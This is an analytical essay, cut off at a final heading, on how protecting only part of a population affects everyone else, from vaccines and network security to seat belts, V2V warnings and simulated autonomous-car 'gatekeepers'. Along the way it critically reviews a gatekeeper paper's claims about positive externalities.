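Epidemiologists describe how fast an infection spreads by its *basic reproduction number*, R₀, the number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) explains how R₀ determines the threshold, the share of the population that must be immune to keep the number of cases from growing. If R₀ is 4 and three quarters of the population are immune, each case infects one person instead of four, so the number of cases stays constant. If more people are immune, the number of cases falls. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/R₀.

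An imperfect vaccine requires higher coverage. If it cuts transmission by a fraction E and a fraction f of people receive it, each case infects R₀(1 − Ef) people. Setting this equal to one gives a coverage threshold of (1 − 1/R₀)/E. For R₀ = 3, a perfect vaccine needs 67% coverage and an 80% effective one needs 83%. A vaccine less than 67% effective could not eliminate the infection even if everyone received it.

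A vaccine protects unvaccinated people by reducing transmission. Fine and colleagues point out that a vaccine that prevented illness without affecting infection or infectiousness would do nothing for them. At the other extreme, researchers have worked on malaria vaccines that would block the parasite's development inside the mosquito. Such a vaccine would not directly protect the person who received it and would help only by reducing transmission.

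Unprotected people benefit somewhat before coverage reaches the threshold, but most of the benefit comes as coverage nears it. A standard equation for the final size of an epidemic shows this. If a perfect vaccine reaches a share f of the population at random, the infected share z of the unvaccinated satisfies z = 1 − exp[−R₀(1 − f)z]. The table gives z for R₀ = 3, with one-sided protection in traffic for comparison.

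| Coverage | Unvaccinated people infected | Fall in total infections | Fall in crashes, one-sided protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 88% | 25% | 36% |
| 40% | 73% | 53% | 64% |
| 60% | 31% | 87% | 84% |
| 67% | 0% | 100% | 89% |

The first 20 percentage points of coverage reduce an unvaccinated person's risk by 6 points, whereas the move from 40% to 60% reduces it by 42. While infection is common, an unvaccinated person who avoids catching it from one contact will probably catch it from another. Protecting a small share of the group therefore reduces the others' risk less when harm spreads quickly than when it happens in separate encounters.

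Once coverage is high, much of a vaccine's value can come from spillover to unvaccinated people. Fine and colleagues report that after conjugate vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* infections were introduced, one to two thirds of the total fall in disease in some populations occurred among people too old to have received them. These vaccines also prevent people from carrying the bacteria in their noses, so vaccinated children were less likely to infect adults.

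### Protecting the best-connected agents

The thresholds above assume that vaccines go to people at random. Fine and colleagues give an example with two groups, in which each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people and each low-risk case infects one other low-risk person. R₀ is 5, so a random programme would have to cover 80% of the population. But only the high-risk group can produce a growing outbreak, so vaccinating 80% of that group is enough. If the high-risk group makes up a tenth of the population, the requirement falls to 8% of the population.

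It is just as easy to overestimate protection from the coverage figure. A programme that vaccinated everybody except the high-risk tenth would reach 90% coverage but do nothing to stop the outbreak among high-risk people. Fine and colleagues describe real clusters of unvaccinated people in religious communities that refuse vaccination and among parents who share doubts about vaccines.

In a network, the agents with the most connections contribute most to the spread of an infection because they are more likely both to catch it and to pass it on. If connections form at random, an agent with ten times as many contacts as another is roughly ten times as likely to be exposed and can expose ten times as many others, so it contributes about a hundred times as much to the spread.

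This makes random protection very inefficient in *scale-free* networks, where most agents have few connections and a few have a very large number. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Immunization of complex networks* that major epidemics can still occur in these networks even when an unrealistically high share of randomly chosen agents is immune. The result assumes no limit on how many connections an agent can have, so it applies less strictly to small networks. Protecting the best-connected agents first works far better. In simulations of one standard type of scale-free network, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* puts the threshold for this strategy at about 16% of agents.

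An operator may not know which agents have the most connections. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) describes a method called acquaintance immunization, which needs no map of the network. It picks agents at random and protects a random contact of each one. If ten computers all connect to one server and to nothing else, picking one of the eleven machines at random selects the server 9% of the time, while picking a random contact of a random machine selects it 91% of the time.

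Agents with many connections may also have a stronger reason to protect themselves. In La's model of large networks, these agents face more attacks and so spend at least as much on security as agents with fewer connections. An agent with a fixed number of connections therefore tends to suffer fewer attacks when the network around it is better connected.

On a road, the closest equivalent to a well-connected agent is a vehicle that spends more time in traffic. Suppose the four protected vehicles among the 24 are taxis that each drive five times as far as any other vehicle, and that encounters rise in proportion to distance driven. One-sided protection then covers 74% of encounters instead of 31%. Measuring coverage by distance would predict this result much better than measuring it by number of vehicles, since the four taxis do half the driving.

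### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

Economists have studied the same question for benefits shared by a whole group. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for combining individual efforts, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. Varian uses the example of a city defended by walls. If there is one wall and its strength depends on the builders' total work, the city's safety depends on the *sum* of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the *best shot*.

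Suppose each of 24 agents is either fully protected or not protected at all. Under the sum rule, each protected agent adds a twenty-fourth of full safety. Under the weakest-link rule, protecting the first 23 adds nothing, and protecting the last provides full safety. For example, if 24 software agents share a password, an intruder needs to break into only one of them. Under the best-shot rule, protecting the first agent provides full safety, and protecting more adds nothing. This would apply if one car with an ice detector could warn all the others in time.

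Within each pair of vehicles, one-sided protection follows the best-shot rule and two-sided protection follows the weakest-link rule. The gap between them widens when each encounter involves more vehicles. If a sixth of a large fleet is protected, 60% of random groups of five contain at least one protected vehicle, but only about one group in 7,800 contains only protected vehicles.

Many systems fall between the sum and the weakest link. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* gives a formula for them that ranks contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The formula gives the sum when every weight is one, and the weakest link when the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Two-sided protection among 24 vehicles fits the formula exactly, with weights of 23 for the least protected vehicle,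 22 for the next, and so on down to zero for the most protected. When the weights descend in this way, each new protected agent adds more to the total than the one before.

In Varian's model, each agent chooses its own effort, and the rule also determines which agent sets the level of safety. Under the sum rule, the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level, because extra effort by anyone else is wasted.

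If agents value safety equally but differ in their costs, a larger group is more likely to include both an agent with low costs and one with very high costs. Varian concludes that adding agents makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. In a weakest-link system, a subsidy would therefore do the most good if it went to the most reluctant agent. Hirshleifer found that in a best-shot system, usually only the agents with the lowest costs should contribute.

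Hirshleifer also found that voluntary effort falls further short of the optimal level under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule. Varian found no difference because, in his model, a single agent makes all the effort under both rules. Hirshleifer and Varian both found a smaller shortfall under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort.

### Why better protection can have fewer users

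In the curves so far, coverage is an input. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) combines a model of how infection spreads with a model of how agents decide whether to buy protection. For each level of coverage, the paper calculates an agent's chance of infection with and without protection. An agent buys protection if the difference, multiplied by the loss from an infection, is more than the price. In equilibrium, the coverage agents expect equals the coverage their decisions produce.

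Their main example uses the same figures as Lelarge's later one. Each computer has ten neighbours on average, and an unprotected computer has a 1% chance of direct infection and a 50% chance of infection from each infected neighbour. Protection always stops direct infection, but how well it stops infection from neighbours can vary.

Perfect protection produces a curve like the one for vaccines. An infected computer would infect about five others if none were protected, so the herd immunity threshold is 80% coverage. Lelarge and Bolot's equations give an unprotected computer a 99% chance of infection when no other computer is protected. That chance is still 89% at 50% coverage, but falls to 14% at 80% and 2% at 90%.

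Lelarge and Bolot found that making protection better can reduce the number of agents who buy it. To see why, compare perfect protection with the leaky kind in Lelarge's example, which lets an infected neighbour through 10% of the time. Both cost 40% of the loss from an infection. Their equations give these outcomes:

| | Computers protected | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect protection | 75% | 10% |
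| Leaky protection, if enough agents adopt it | 97% | 15% |
| Leaky protection, if nobody adopts it | 0% | 99% |

Once three quarters of the computers have perfect protection, so little infection remains that an unprotected computer has only a 40% chance of catching it. Protection costs 40% of the loss from an infection, so buying it is no longer worthwhile and adoption stops. If three quarters have the leaky version, the infection still spreads widely, with a 94% chance of infection for an unprotected computer and 42% for a protected one. Protection then reduces the risk by 51 percentage points, which is worth more than the price, so more agents buy it.

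In this example, perfect protection has fewer buyers than the leaky version but leaves 10% of computers infected, compared with 15% for the leaky version at its best. A regulator who judged the two products by coverage alone would wrongly choose the leaky one.

Leaky protection may also fail to catch on, because it lowers the first buyer's risk of infection by 36 percentage points, which is not enough to justify the price. By the same equations, about a quarter of the computers must have leaky protection before others gain by buying it. Perfect protection doesn't have this problem because its first buyer avoids almost certain infection.

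The barrier is worst for protection that stops only direct infection, not infection from neighbours. A lone buyer would still almost certainly catch the infection from a neighbour, so the purchase would be worth only 0.007% of the loss. If every other computer had this protection, the last buyer would gain 1% of the loss, about 140 times as much. Universal adoption would eliminate infection, yet at any price between those two values the network could stay unprotected, with 99% of its computers infected.

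### What the favourable curves assume

The figures for pairs of vehicles assume that vehicles mix randomly. Suppose 12 of the 24 vehicles have one-sided protection, but they all use one road while the 12 unprotected vehicles use another. Protection then prevents 50% of crashes instead of 76%, and unprotected vehicles gain nothing because they never meet a protected one. With two-sided protection, the same separation raises the share of crashes prevented from 24% to 50%. A city testing a radio warning system might therefore do better to equip all the vehicles in one district than to spread the same number of devices across the city.

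Whether gatekeepers fail independently matters mainly at high coverage. Suppose every vehicle has a one-sided gatekeeper that works 80% of the time. If the gatekeepers fail independently, both fail in only 4% of the encounters that would otherwise end in a crash. If they all fail in the same situations, for instance because they run the same software, both fail in 20%. With a sixth of the fleet protected, the difference is negligible because two protected vehicles seldom meet. A trial at low coverage would therefore provide little evidence about failures that gatekeepers have in common. Lelarge and Bolot make a similar independence assumption about contagion, giving each infected neighbour a separate chance of passing on the infection.

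Infection models also assume that only the harm spreads, although some fixes for software agents can spread too. Fine and colleagues warn health officials against relying on target thresholds and remark that "models are just tautologies of their assumptions". They usually advise aiming for full coverage, knowing that it is unattainable, and hoping to pass whatever the true threshold is.

All these curves hold behaviour fixed except for the decision to buy protection. When a sixth of a large fleet has one-sided protection, an unprotected vehicle's risk falls by a sixth. If its driver starts to expect other cars to give way and takes chances that raise the risk of each encounter by a fifth, the benefit disappears, since 5/6 × 6/5 = 1. Attackers can adapt too. Lelarge notes that his model assumes random attacks, and that a real attacker who can see which computers are protected may exploit that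 information.

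## Models in which partial adoption raises risk

Partial adoption can leave unprotected agents in more danger than if nobody had protection. A threat may move on to them, or people may take more chances because they feel safer. Drivers with a warning system may also take its silence to mean that the road is clear.

### When a threat moves to the neighbours

Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who picks one of several identical houses at random. With ten houses and one certain burglary, each house faces a 10% risk. If one owner installs an alarm that never fails and puts up a sign saying so, the burglar picks from the other nine. The risk to each of those houses rises to 1/9, or about 11.1%, and there is still one burglary.

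The direct effect is therefore 11.1 percentage points, the spillover effect is minus 1.1, and the overall effect is zero. A researcher who compared houses with and without alarms would find the alarm completely effective, even though it had not lowered the overall rate.

Each alarm also makes the next one more valuable. With five alarms in the street, each house without one faces a 20% risk, and with nine, the last house is certain to be burgled. Suppose a burglary costs $10,000 and an alarm costs $1,500. The first alarm saves its buyer only $1,000, so nobody wants to go first. But once four houses have alarms, each of the other six owners expects to lose $1,667 and gains by buying one, so they all do. Each owner has then paid $1,500 to avoid an original expected loss of $1,000, so tipping leaves them all worse off, whereas it left all the airlines better off when they began screening bags.

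This result depends on the burglar always finding another house. If alarms make some burglars give up, the total number of burglaries falls. The unprotected houses are no worse off only if that total falls by at least the share of houses with alarms. If one house in ten has an alarm, it must fall by at least a tenth.

A burglar alarm raises the neighbours' risk only if burglars can see which houses have one. Kunreuther and Heal consider an owner who tells only the police about the alarm. Burglars can't know to avoid that house, so the neighbours' risk doesn't rise, and it may fall if burglars know that some houses in the area have hidden alarms. LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars, works this way. But the owner of a hidden alarm gains less than the owner of a visible one, because the house is just as likely to be a target as before.

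Most road hazards aren't aimed at particular victims, so this model fits cars poorly, except when a car avoids a hazard by swerving into someone else's path. It fits software agents better if an attacker can test them one by one and move on to one without a monitor.

### When protection makes people take more chances

Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks, which is now called *risk compensation* or the Peltzman effect. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had required several new safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. Most of these make a crash less harmful to the people inside the car, which gives the driver less reason to avoid one.

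Total harm is the number of crashes times the average harm in each. Cafe Hayek's *What Peltzman Found* (2006) explains that seat belts reduce the harm per crash but may increase the number of crashes, and that which effect is larger is an empirical question. Suppose belts cut the harm to occupants by 40% per crash, and drivers who wear them have 20% more crashes. Occupants still suffer 28% less harm, because 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. But the belts don't protect pedestrians, who face 20% more crashes. Crashes would have to rise by about 67% before belts stopped helping occupants, whereas any increase is bad for pedestrians.

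Peltzman concluded that a rise in deaths among people outside cars had offset the gains to occupants. Robertson (1977) disputed this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, citing studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. He objected that Peltzman's statistics combined different kinds of deaths. When he changed the model to account for motorcycles, the results favoured regulation. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it.

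The size of the response is still hard to estimate. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that police reports cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who avoided one. Participants in controlled experiments face no physical danger, so they have little reason to trade safety for speed as they might on a real road. Maheshri and Winston nevertheless cite credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths.

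Unlike a seat belt, a gatekeeper acts before a crash, so it can also protect people outside the car. If it stops half of all dangerous situations from becoming crashes, those situations would have to double to cancel the benefit to pedestrians. This could happen if a developer let a car drive more aggressively, believing the gatekeeper would catch its mistakes.

### When others take advantage of a cautious agent

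The people around a protected agent may change their behaviour too. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. If they know a self-driving car will stop, they can step out in front of it.

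An economics blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), illustrates the game with these payoffs, which are the blogger's, not Millard-Ball's.

| | The car goes | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **The pedestrian goes** | Pedestrian −5, car −3 | Pedestrian 3, car 1 |
| **The pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 1, car 3 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. Either the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian goes and the car stops. Road rules and custom usually determine which one occurs. But if the car always stops, the pedestrian gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so the pedestrian always goes.

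With partial adoption, the outcome depends on whether pedestrians can recognise the self-driving cars. Suppose they can't, and that self-driving cars always stop while human drivers never do. If a is the share of self-driving cars, stepping out is worth 3a − 5(1 − a) on average and waiting is worth 1 − a. Pedestrians therefore step out when more than two thirds of cars are self-driving. If the share is 70%, three in ten pedestrians who step out would meet a car that doesn't stop, so human-driven cars would hit more people than when pedestrians waited.

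That threshold is very sensitive to the payoff assigned to being hit. If the blog had used −1,000 instead of −5, which seems closer to how people regard a serious injury, pedestrians would wait until 99.7% of cars were self-driving. Human drivers would probably also learn to expect people in the road and stop for them. So injuries would rise a lot only if pedestrians changed their habits before drivers did and cared little about a small chance of death.

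If pedestrians can recognise self-driving cars, they may take advantage of them by crossing in front of them, whatever share of traffic those cars make up. They can still wait for human drivers to pass, so the main harm is delay. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people may be unable to tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones during a slow rollout, which would make them more hesitant to cross. Labelling self-driving cars would remove this uncertainty, but it would also show pedestrians which cars they could exploit.

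Millard-Ball mostly predicts slow traffic. He imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross wherever they like, and suggests that self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another because the other car can be relied on to brake. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he finds that this disadvantage may slow adoption. Exploiting cautious cars could therefore limit their benefits by discouraging people from buying them, even if nobody were injured.

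The game is only a rough guide to behaviour. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models and found that drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals do not follow the Nash equilibrium.

### When drivers rely on the absence of a warning

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication lets a car that detects a hazard warn other equipped cars by radio. *On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2022) presents a model in which these warnings can make accidents more common, although one might expect them to help equipped drivers without making anyone else less safe.

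Each driver chooses to drive carefully or recklessly. A reckless driver loses r if there is an accident and nothing if there isn't. A careful driver avoids the accident but loses time worth 1 if there turns out to be none. If the probability of an accident is P, the expected loss is rP for a reckless driver and 1 − P for a careful one. A driver therefore prefers to be careful when P is above 1/(1 + r). P rises with the number of reckless drivers.

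A driver who gets a warning knows there has been an accident and drives carefully. But an equipped driver who gets no warning has some evidence that the road is clear, and so is more willing to drive recklessly than an unequipped driver, who never gets warnings and so learns nothing from their absence.

In one of Gould and Brown's examples, an accident is 20 times as bad as the time lost by driving carefully, so drivers are careful if the probability of an accident is above 1/21, or 4.8%. The probability is 10% even if everyone is careful, so without warnings everyone drives carefully and it stays at 10%.

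Now 70% of cars receive warnings, and the system detects 63% of accidents. If everyone still drove carefully, the probability of an accident when there was no warning would be only 3.9%. This is below 4.8%, so equipped drivers start to become reckless, and more do so until the risk without a warning is back up to 4.8%. By then, the overall probability of an accident has risen from 10% to 11.9%, although only about 2.6% of all drivers have become reckless.

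Unequipped drivers gain slightly in this example, because careful drivers in the model always avoid accidents and their caution is wasted less often. The average cost to drivers falls from 0.90 to about 0.88, while accidents become 19% more likely. Gould and Brown note that reducing accidents and reducing drivers' total costs can conflict. On a real road, a reckless driver can hit a careful one, so the extra accidents would probably harm unequipped drivers more than they do in the model.

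The system's designers can also choose the *signalling probability*, which is how often the system shows a warning after detecting an accident. In another of Gould and Brown's examples, 90% of cars are equipped and r is 3. The probability of an accident is 25% if the system shows no warnings, about 34% if it shows 43% of them, and about 30% if it shows them all. Showing only some of the warnings is the worst policy here because drivers who see no warning are still reassured, while too few drivers are told to slow down.

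A longer version of the paper, *Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, adds false alarms to the model. If these are common enough, even warned drivers may drive recklessly. But warnings can increase accidents even without false alarms, so better detectors alone would not solve the problem.

### A correction, and what happens as coverage rises

*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) found a flaw in how Gould and Brown's original model calculates the probability of an accident. The number of reckless drivers varies because equipped drivers behave differently with and without a warning. Gould and Brown calculated the risk from the average number of reckless drivers, whereas Liu and colleagues calculate the risk for each situation and then average the results.

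The correction matters when risk does not rise in a straight line with the share of reckless drivers. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.05 + 0.20√z, where z is that share. If z is 64% half the time and zero the other half, the two risks are 21% and 5%, which average 13%. The original method uses the average share, 32%, which gives a risk of 16%. Risk rises in a straight line in the two earlier examples, so the correction does not change them.

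In symbols, let q be the probability that the system detects an accident and β the signalling probability. A warning then appears with probability Pβq, and the corrected equation is

P = (1 − Pβq) × p(reckless drivers without a warning) + Pβq × p(reckless drivers with a warning)

where p turns a share of reckless drivers into a probability of an accident. P appears on both sides because accidents cause warnings, warnings change how people drive, and their driving affects the number of accidents.

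Liu and colleagues then asked what happens as coverage rises. In their numerical example, r is 3.35, p(z) is the curve above, and the system detects an accident with probability 0.9√y, where y is coverage. They compare signalling probabilities of 5% and 35% with the best choice at each level of coverage. Their formulas give these probabilities of an accident:

| Coverage | 5% of warnings shown | 35% of warnings shown | Best choice at each level |
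|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.99% | 22.99% | 22.99% |
| 50% | 22.99% | 22.99% | 22.99% |
| 80% | 22.99% | 22.99% | 22.96% |
| 85% | 23.26% | 22.99% | 22.69% |
| 90% | 23.77% | 22.99% | 22.39% |
| 95% | 23.79% | 23.11% | 22.00% |
| 100% | 23.81% | 23.52% | 21.19% |

The 22.99% is 1/(1 + r), the risk at which an unequipped driver is equally willing to be careful or reckless. With no equipped cars, about 81% of drivers are reckless, which produces this risk. Equipped drivers are all reckless unless they see a warning, so rising coverage would increase the risk on its own. But more of the unequipped drivers become careful in response, so the risk stays the same.

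When the system shows 5% of warnings, every unequipped driver is careful by the time coverage reaches about 82%, so no more of them can become careful to offset added risk. Each new equipped car then replaces a careful driver with one who is usually reckless, and accidents become more likely. Above about 90%, the risk is high enough that some equipped drivers are careful even without a warning, and the risk almost stops rising. When the system shows 35% of warnings, drivers slow down more often, and the risk doesn't start to rise until coverage reaches about 94%.

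The increase is less than one percentage point in both cases. Liu and colleagues call it modest but say it can be larger with other numbers. Coverage also has to be very high before the warnings in this example have any effect, whereas the most striking claims about gatekeepers concern low coverage.

### Why the best signalling policy removes the effect

Liu and colleagues prove that if designers choose the best signalling probability at each level of coverage, accidents never become more likely as coverage rises. The best choice is always to show either no warnings or all of them. If the system shows none, equipped drivers know no more than anyone else, so coverage doesn't affect the risk, which would stay at 22.99% in the example.

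If the system shows every warning, the risk falls below 22.99% once coverage passes about 79%, because enough drivers then slow down after a warning. By then, everyone who sees no warning is already reckless, so equipping another car can't make its driver more reckless. It does make that driver slow down when a warning appears, so the risk keeps falling. The designers can always choose the policy with the lower risk, and that risk can't rise, because one policy's risk stays constant while the other's falls.

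In this example, showing every warning is at least as good as any other policy at every level of coverage. But in the earlier example with 90% of cars equipped, the best policy is to show none, which amounts to switching the system off. Liu and colleagues show that warnings can reduce accidents only if r is below (1 − p(0))/p(1). This limit is 3.8 in their own example, where r is 3.35, and 2.25 in the earlier one, where r is 3. If accidents are very costly, drivers are already careful without warnings, so their caution can fall further.

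To find the best policy, designers would need to know how bad drivers consider an accident to be and how recklessness affects risk. The model also assumes that drivers correctly judge what the absence of a warning means, and it uses the same probability for the accident that triggers a warning and for any accidents that follow. Neither paper tests these assumptions on real drivers. A gatekeeper that brakes without showing the driver anything would avoid the problem, at least until drivers came to rely on it.

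### How to check a real system

Each of these effects needs particular conditions, which an operator can look for before or during a partial rollout.

| Effect | What it needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The threat moves to others | The threat can find another target and can tell who has protection, or the protected agent avoids harm by pushing it towards a neighbour | Whether losses among unprotected agents rise as losses among protected ones fall |
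| Protected agents take more chances | They notice the protection, can give up some of the safety for speed or convenience, and put others at risk when they do | Whether the same agents drive faster, follow more closely or accept riskier tasks after they get the protection |
| Others exploit cautious agents | Others gain by making an agent give way, and either recognise the cautious ones or expect nearly everyone to be cautious | Whether people step out or cut in more often in front of protected agents, and whether they start to do the same to unprotected ones |
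| Agents rely on the absence of a warning | Protected agents know that they would probably get a warning, and become less careful when they don't | How protected agents behave when there is no warning, compared with unprotected agents in the same conditions |

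## Simulated traffic: gatekeepers in part of a vehicle fleet

Walters and colleagues tested their gatekeepers in simulated traffic, which can be rerun thousands of times while changing only how many cars have protection. Gatekeepers made the simulated cars safer on average, but the paper does not show whether cars without them benefited, so the results do not establish its claim of significant positive externalities at low coverage.

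### From preferences to a risk score

The gatekeeper measures danger by *Cumulative Risk Exposure* (CRE). The calculation starts with a *preference distribution*, in which the people responsible for the system assign a high probability to outcomes they want and a low probability to those they don't. The penalty for an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its assigned probability. An outcome assigned a probability of 50% has a penalty of 0.7, while one assigned 1% has a penalty of 4.6.

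The gatekeeper forecasts what might happen at each future step. The risk at one step is

G = E[−ln p̃] ± H/β

where p̃ is the preference distribution, E is the average over the forecasts, H is a term for uncertainty, and β sets how much that term matters. The formula comes from the *free energy principle*, a theory in which intelligent agents perceive and act so as to reduce surprise. Subtracting the uncertainty term favours actions that would teach the agent something, which suits research. Adding it favours actions with predictable results, which Walters and colleagues think may be better when safety is critical.

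CRE adds up the risk over the steps ahead:

CRE = Σ γᵗGₜ

The discount factor γ gives less weight to later steps if it is below one.

One can build the preference distribution from a loss L, which is higher for worse outcomes, by setting p̃(L) = e^(−βL)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty is then βL + ln Z, which rises linearly with the loss. A larger β means a stronger preference for small losses. For example, if people consider a loss of 0 a hundred times as desirable as a loss of 10, β is ln(100)/10, or about 0.46.

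In the traffic experiment, the gatekeepers have complete information about the simulated road, and Walters and colleagues assume that the loss captures everything that matters. They therefore drop the uncertainty term. They also drop β and ln Z, which don't affect which of two plans has the lower risk. This leaves

CRE = Σ γᵗE[Lₜ]

which is the expected loss over the next few steps, with later losses discounted. As the paper acknowledges, this is the same as the standard measure of discounted expected utility. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to forecast losses and drive more carefully when they look high. It doesn't test whether the free energy principle adds anything.

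The loss at each step depends on speed, collisions and defensive driving. It is lower when a car is near its target speed, and a collision adds a large fixed penalty. The defensive-driving score falls when other cars are close, and more so when they are closing in. Apart from a small constant for closeness itself, a neighbour closing at 10 metres per second lowers the score four times as much as one closing at 5. This reduction halves if the neighbour is twice as far away, and halves again for each lane between them. A tailgater also lowers the score of the car in front, so the loss includes some of the danger that one car imposes on another even if they never collide.

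### How a gatekeeper takes over

Each gatekeeper can switch its car between two driving styles. "Hotshot" cars tailgate and push into other lanes more readily, while "Defensive" cars keep a safer distance. Both styles use the same standard rules for keeping distance and changing lanes, with different settings.

Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulates 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calculates the car's CRE. It then replaces this number with the average for nearby gatekeepers. If the average rises above 2.2, the gatekeeper switches the car to Defensive, and if it falls below 1.8, the gatekeeper switches the car back to Hotshot. These limits are 1.1 and 0.9 times a basic threshold of 2. The gap between them stops the car from changing style every time its risk fluctuates around 2.

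In an invented example, ordinary driving has a cost of 0.1 per step, a crash adds 20, and γ is one. If 8 of the 128 futures contain a crash, the CRE is 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 8/128 = 2.25, and a gatekeeper with no other gatekeepers nearby switches its car to Defensive. Seven crashes would give a CRE of 2.09, which is too low to trigger the switch. The gatekeeper returns a Defensive car to Hotshot when five or fewer futures contain a crash.

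With averaging, a gatekeeper's decision also depends on the danger to other protected cars. If one car has a CRE of 1.5 and its protected neighbour has 3.1, the average is 2.3, so both become Defensive. Alone, the first car would have stayed a Hotshot. This directly addresses part of the externality, because one car slows down partly to protect another. But averaging can also stop a car in danger from switching. If a car with a CRE of 3 has two protected neighbours with 1.5 each, the average is 2, and none of them switches.

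The average appears to include only cars with gatekeepers. An unprotected car's danger would then affect the average only if it also raised a protected car's loss, for instance by bringing the two cars close together. With few gatekeepers in the fleet, many of them would have no neighbour to share information with and would act on their own forecasts.

A switch also takes ten steps, because the car's settings change gradually. If they change at a constant rate and the forecast shows a crash four steps ahead, the car will be only 40% of the way to Defensive by then.

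Walters and colleagues don't explain what a gatekeeper varied between its 128 simulated futures. They describe the cars' driving rules as deterministic and the gatekeepers' simulations as fully observable, so the futures would all be identical unless the gatekeeper varied something.

### Four gatekeepers and twelve

The simulated motorway had 24 cars. Twelve were "alters", background traffic that drove in a fixed style and changed lanes more aggressively than the simulator's standard drivers. The other twelve were "egos", the cars under study. In one configuration, four egos (17% of all cars) had gatekeepers and the other eight stayed Hotshot throughout. In another, all twelve egos (50% of all cars) had gatekeepers.

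Walters and colleagues compared these configurations with two baselines, one in which all twelve egos were always Hotshot and one in which they were always Defensive. They ran each of the four cases 1,200 times, with up to 80 steps per run.

The Hotshot baseline had the best speed scores, but it had many more collisions and a higher average loss than the Defensive baseline. With twelve gatekeepers, the egos' speed scores were close to Hotshot levels during the first half of the run, while their defensive-driving scores approached Defensive levels. At around step 25, their loss was well below that of either baseline. Typically, only 10% to 40% of egos were driving defensively at any one time.

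With twelve gatekeepers, crashes also stayed close to the Defensive baseline for the first half of the run, but then rose above it. The first half was harder because the egos started out faster than the background traffic and had to find a way through it. The paper doesn't explain why the gatekeepers did worse later.

With four gatekeepers, crash results were only "slightly but measurably better" than in the Hotshot baseline. This is the only result on crashes at low coverage, and it is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that gatekeepers bring "significant positive externalities" even at that level. If one gatekeeper were enough to make any encounter between two cars safe, gatekeepers in four of the 24 cars would prevent 31% of crashes.

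Walters and colleagues describe the improvement as growing in proportion to the number of gatekeepers. But the experiment tested only two levels of coverage besides zero, too few to distinguish a steady improvement from one that begins slowly and speeds up.

### Which crashes count

The paper doesn't give separate results for the eight unprotected egos in the four-gatekeeper runs, so readers can't compare them with egos in the Hotshot baseline to check for a spillover. It also gives no separate results for the twelve background cars, which never had gatekeepers and might have benefited too.

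The paper does not make clear which cars the crash count covers. According to its description of the method, the simulation tracked four "online" egos, meaning egos with gatekeepers, and ended the run if one of them crashed, which suggests that the count covers only those four cars. But according to the results caption, the crash curve counts the runs in which "an ego" had crashed by each step, which suggests that it covers all twelve. It is also unclear which four cars the simulation would have tracked in the baselines, where no car had a gatekeeper.

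If the curve counts only the four protected cars, the small improvement means that gatekeepers did little for the cars that carried them, and the curve doesn't show what happened to the others. If it counts all twelve egos, four protected and eight unprotected, very different effects could produce the same result. Suppose each ego in the Hotshot baseline has a 10% chance of crashing, independently of the others. The table gives three hypothetical ways the share of runs with a crash could fall from 72% to 68%.

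| | Crash risk of each protected ego | Crash risk of each unprotected ego | Runs with at least one ego crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotshot baseline | none protected | 10% | 72% |
| Only protected cars benefit | 7.1% | 10% | 68% |
| Only unprotected cars benefit | 10% | 8.6% | 68% |
| Protected cars benefit, others suffer | 0% | 13.3% | 68% |

Unprotected cars are no better off in the first of these three cases, safer in the second and in more danger in the third.

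The rules for ending a run may also have affected the count. A run ended if six or more vehicles had crashed, which the paper calls a jam. If the simulation tracked only four cars, a jam among the others would end the run before those four could crash. Jams were probably most common in the Hotshot baseline, so this rule could have made the baseline look safer than it was and the gatekeepers look less useful.

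In the experiment, egos drove better on average when some or all of them had gatekeepers, and the improvement was much larger when twelve had them than when four did. The paper's phrase "safer roads for everyone" goes beyond this result, because "everyone" includes the cars for which there are no separate results.

### Perfect information and reckless drivers

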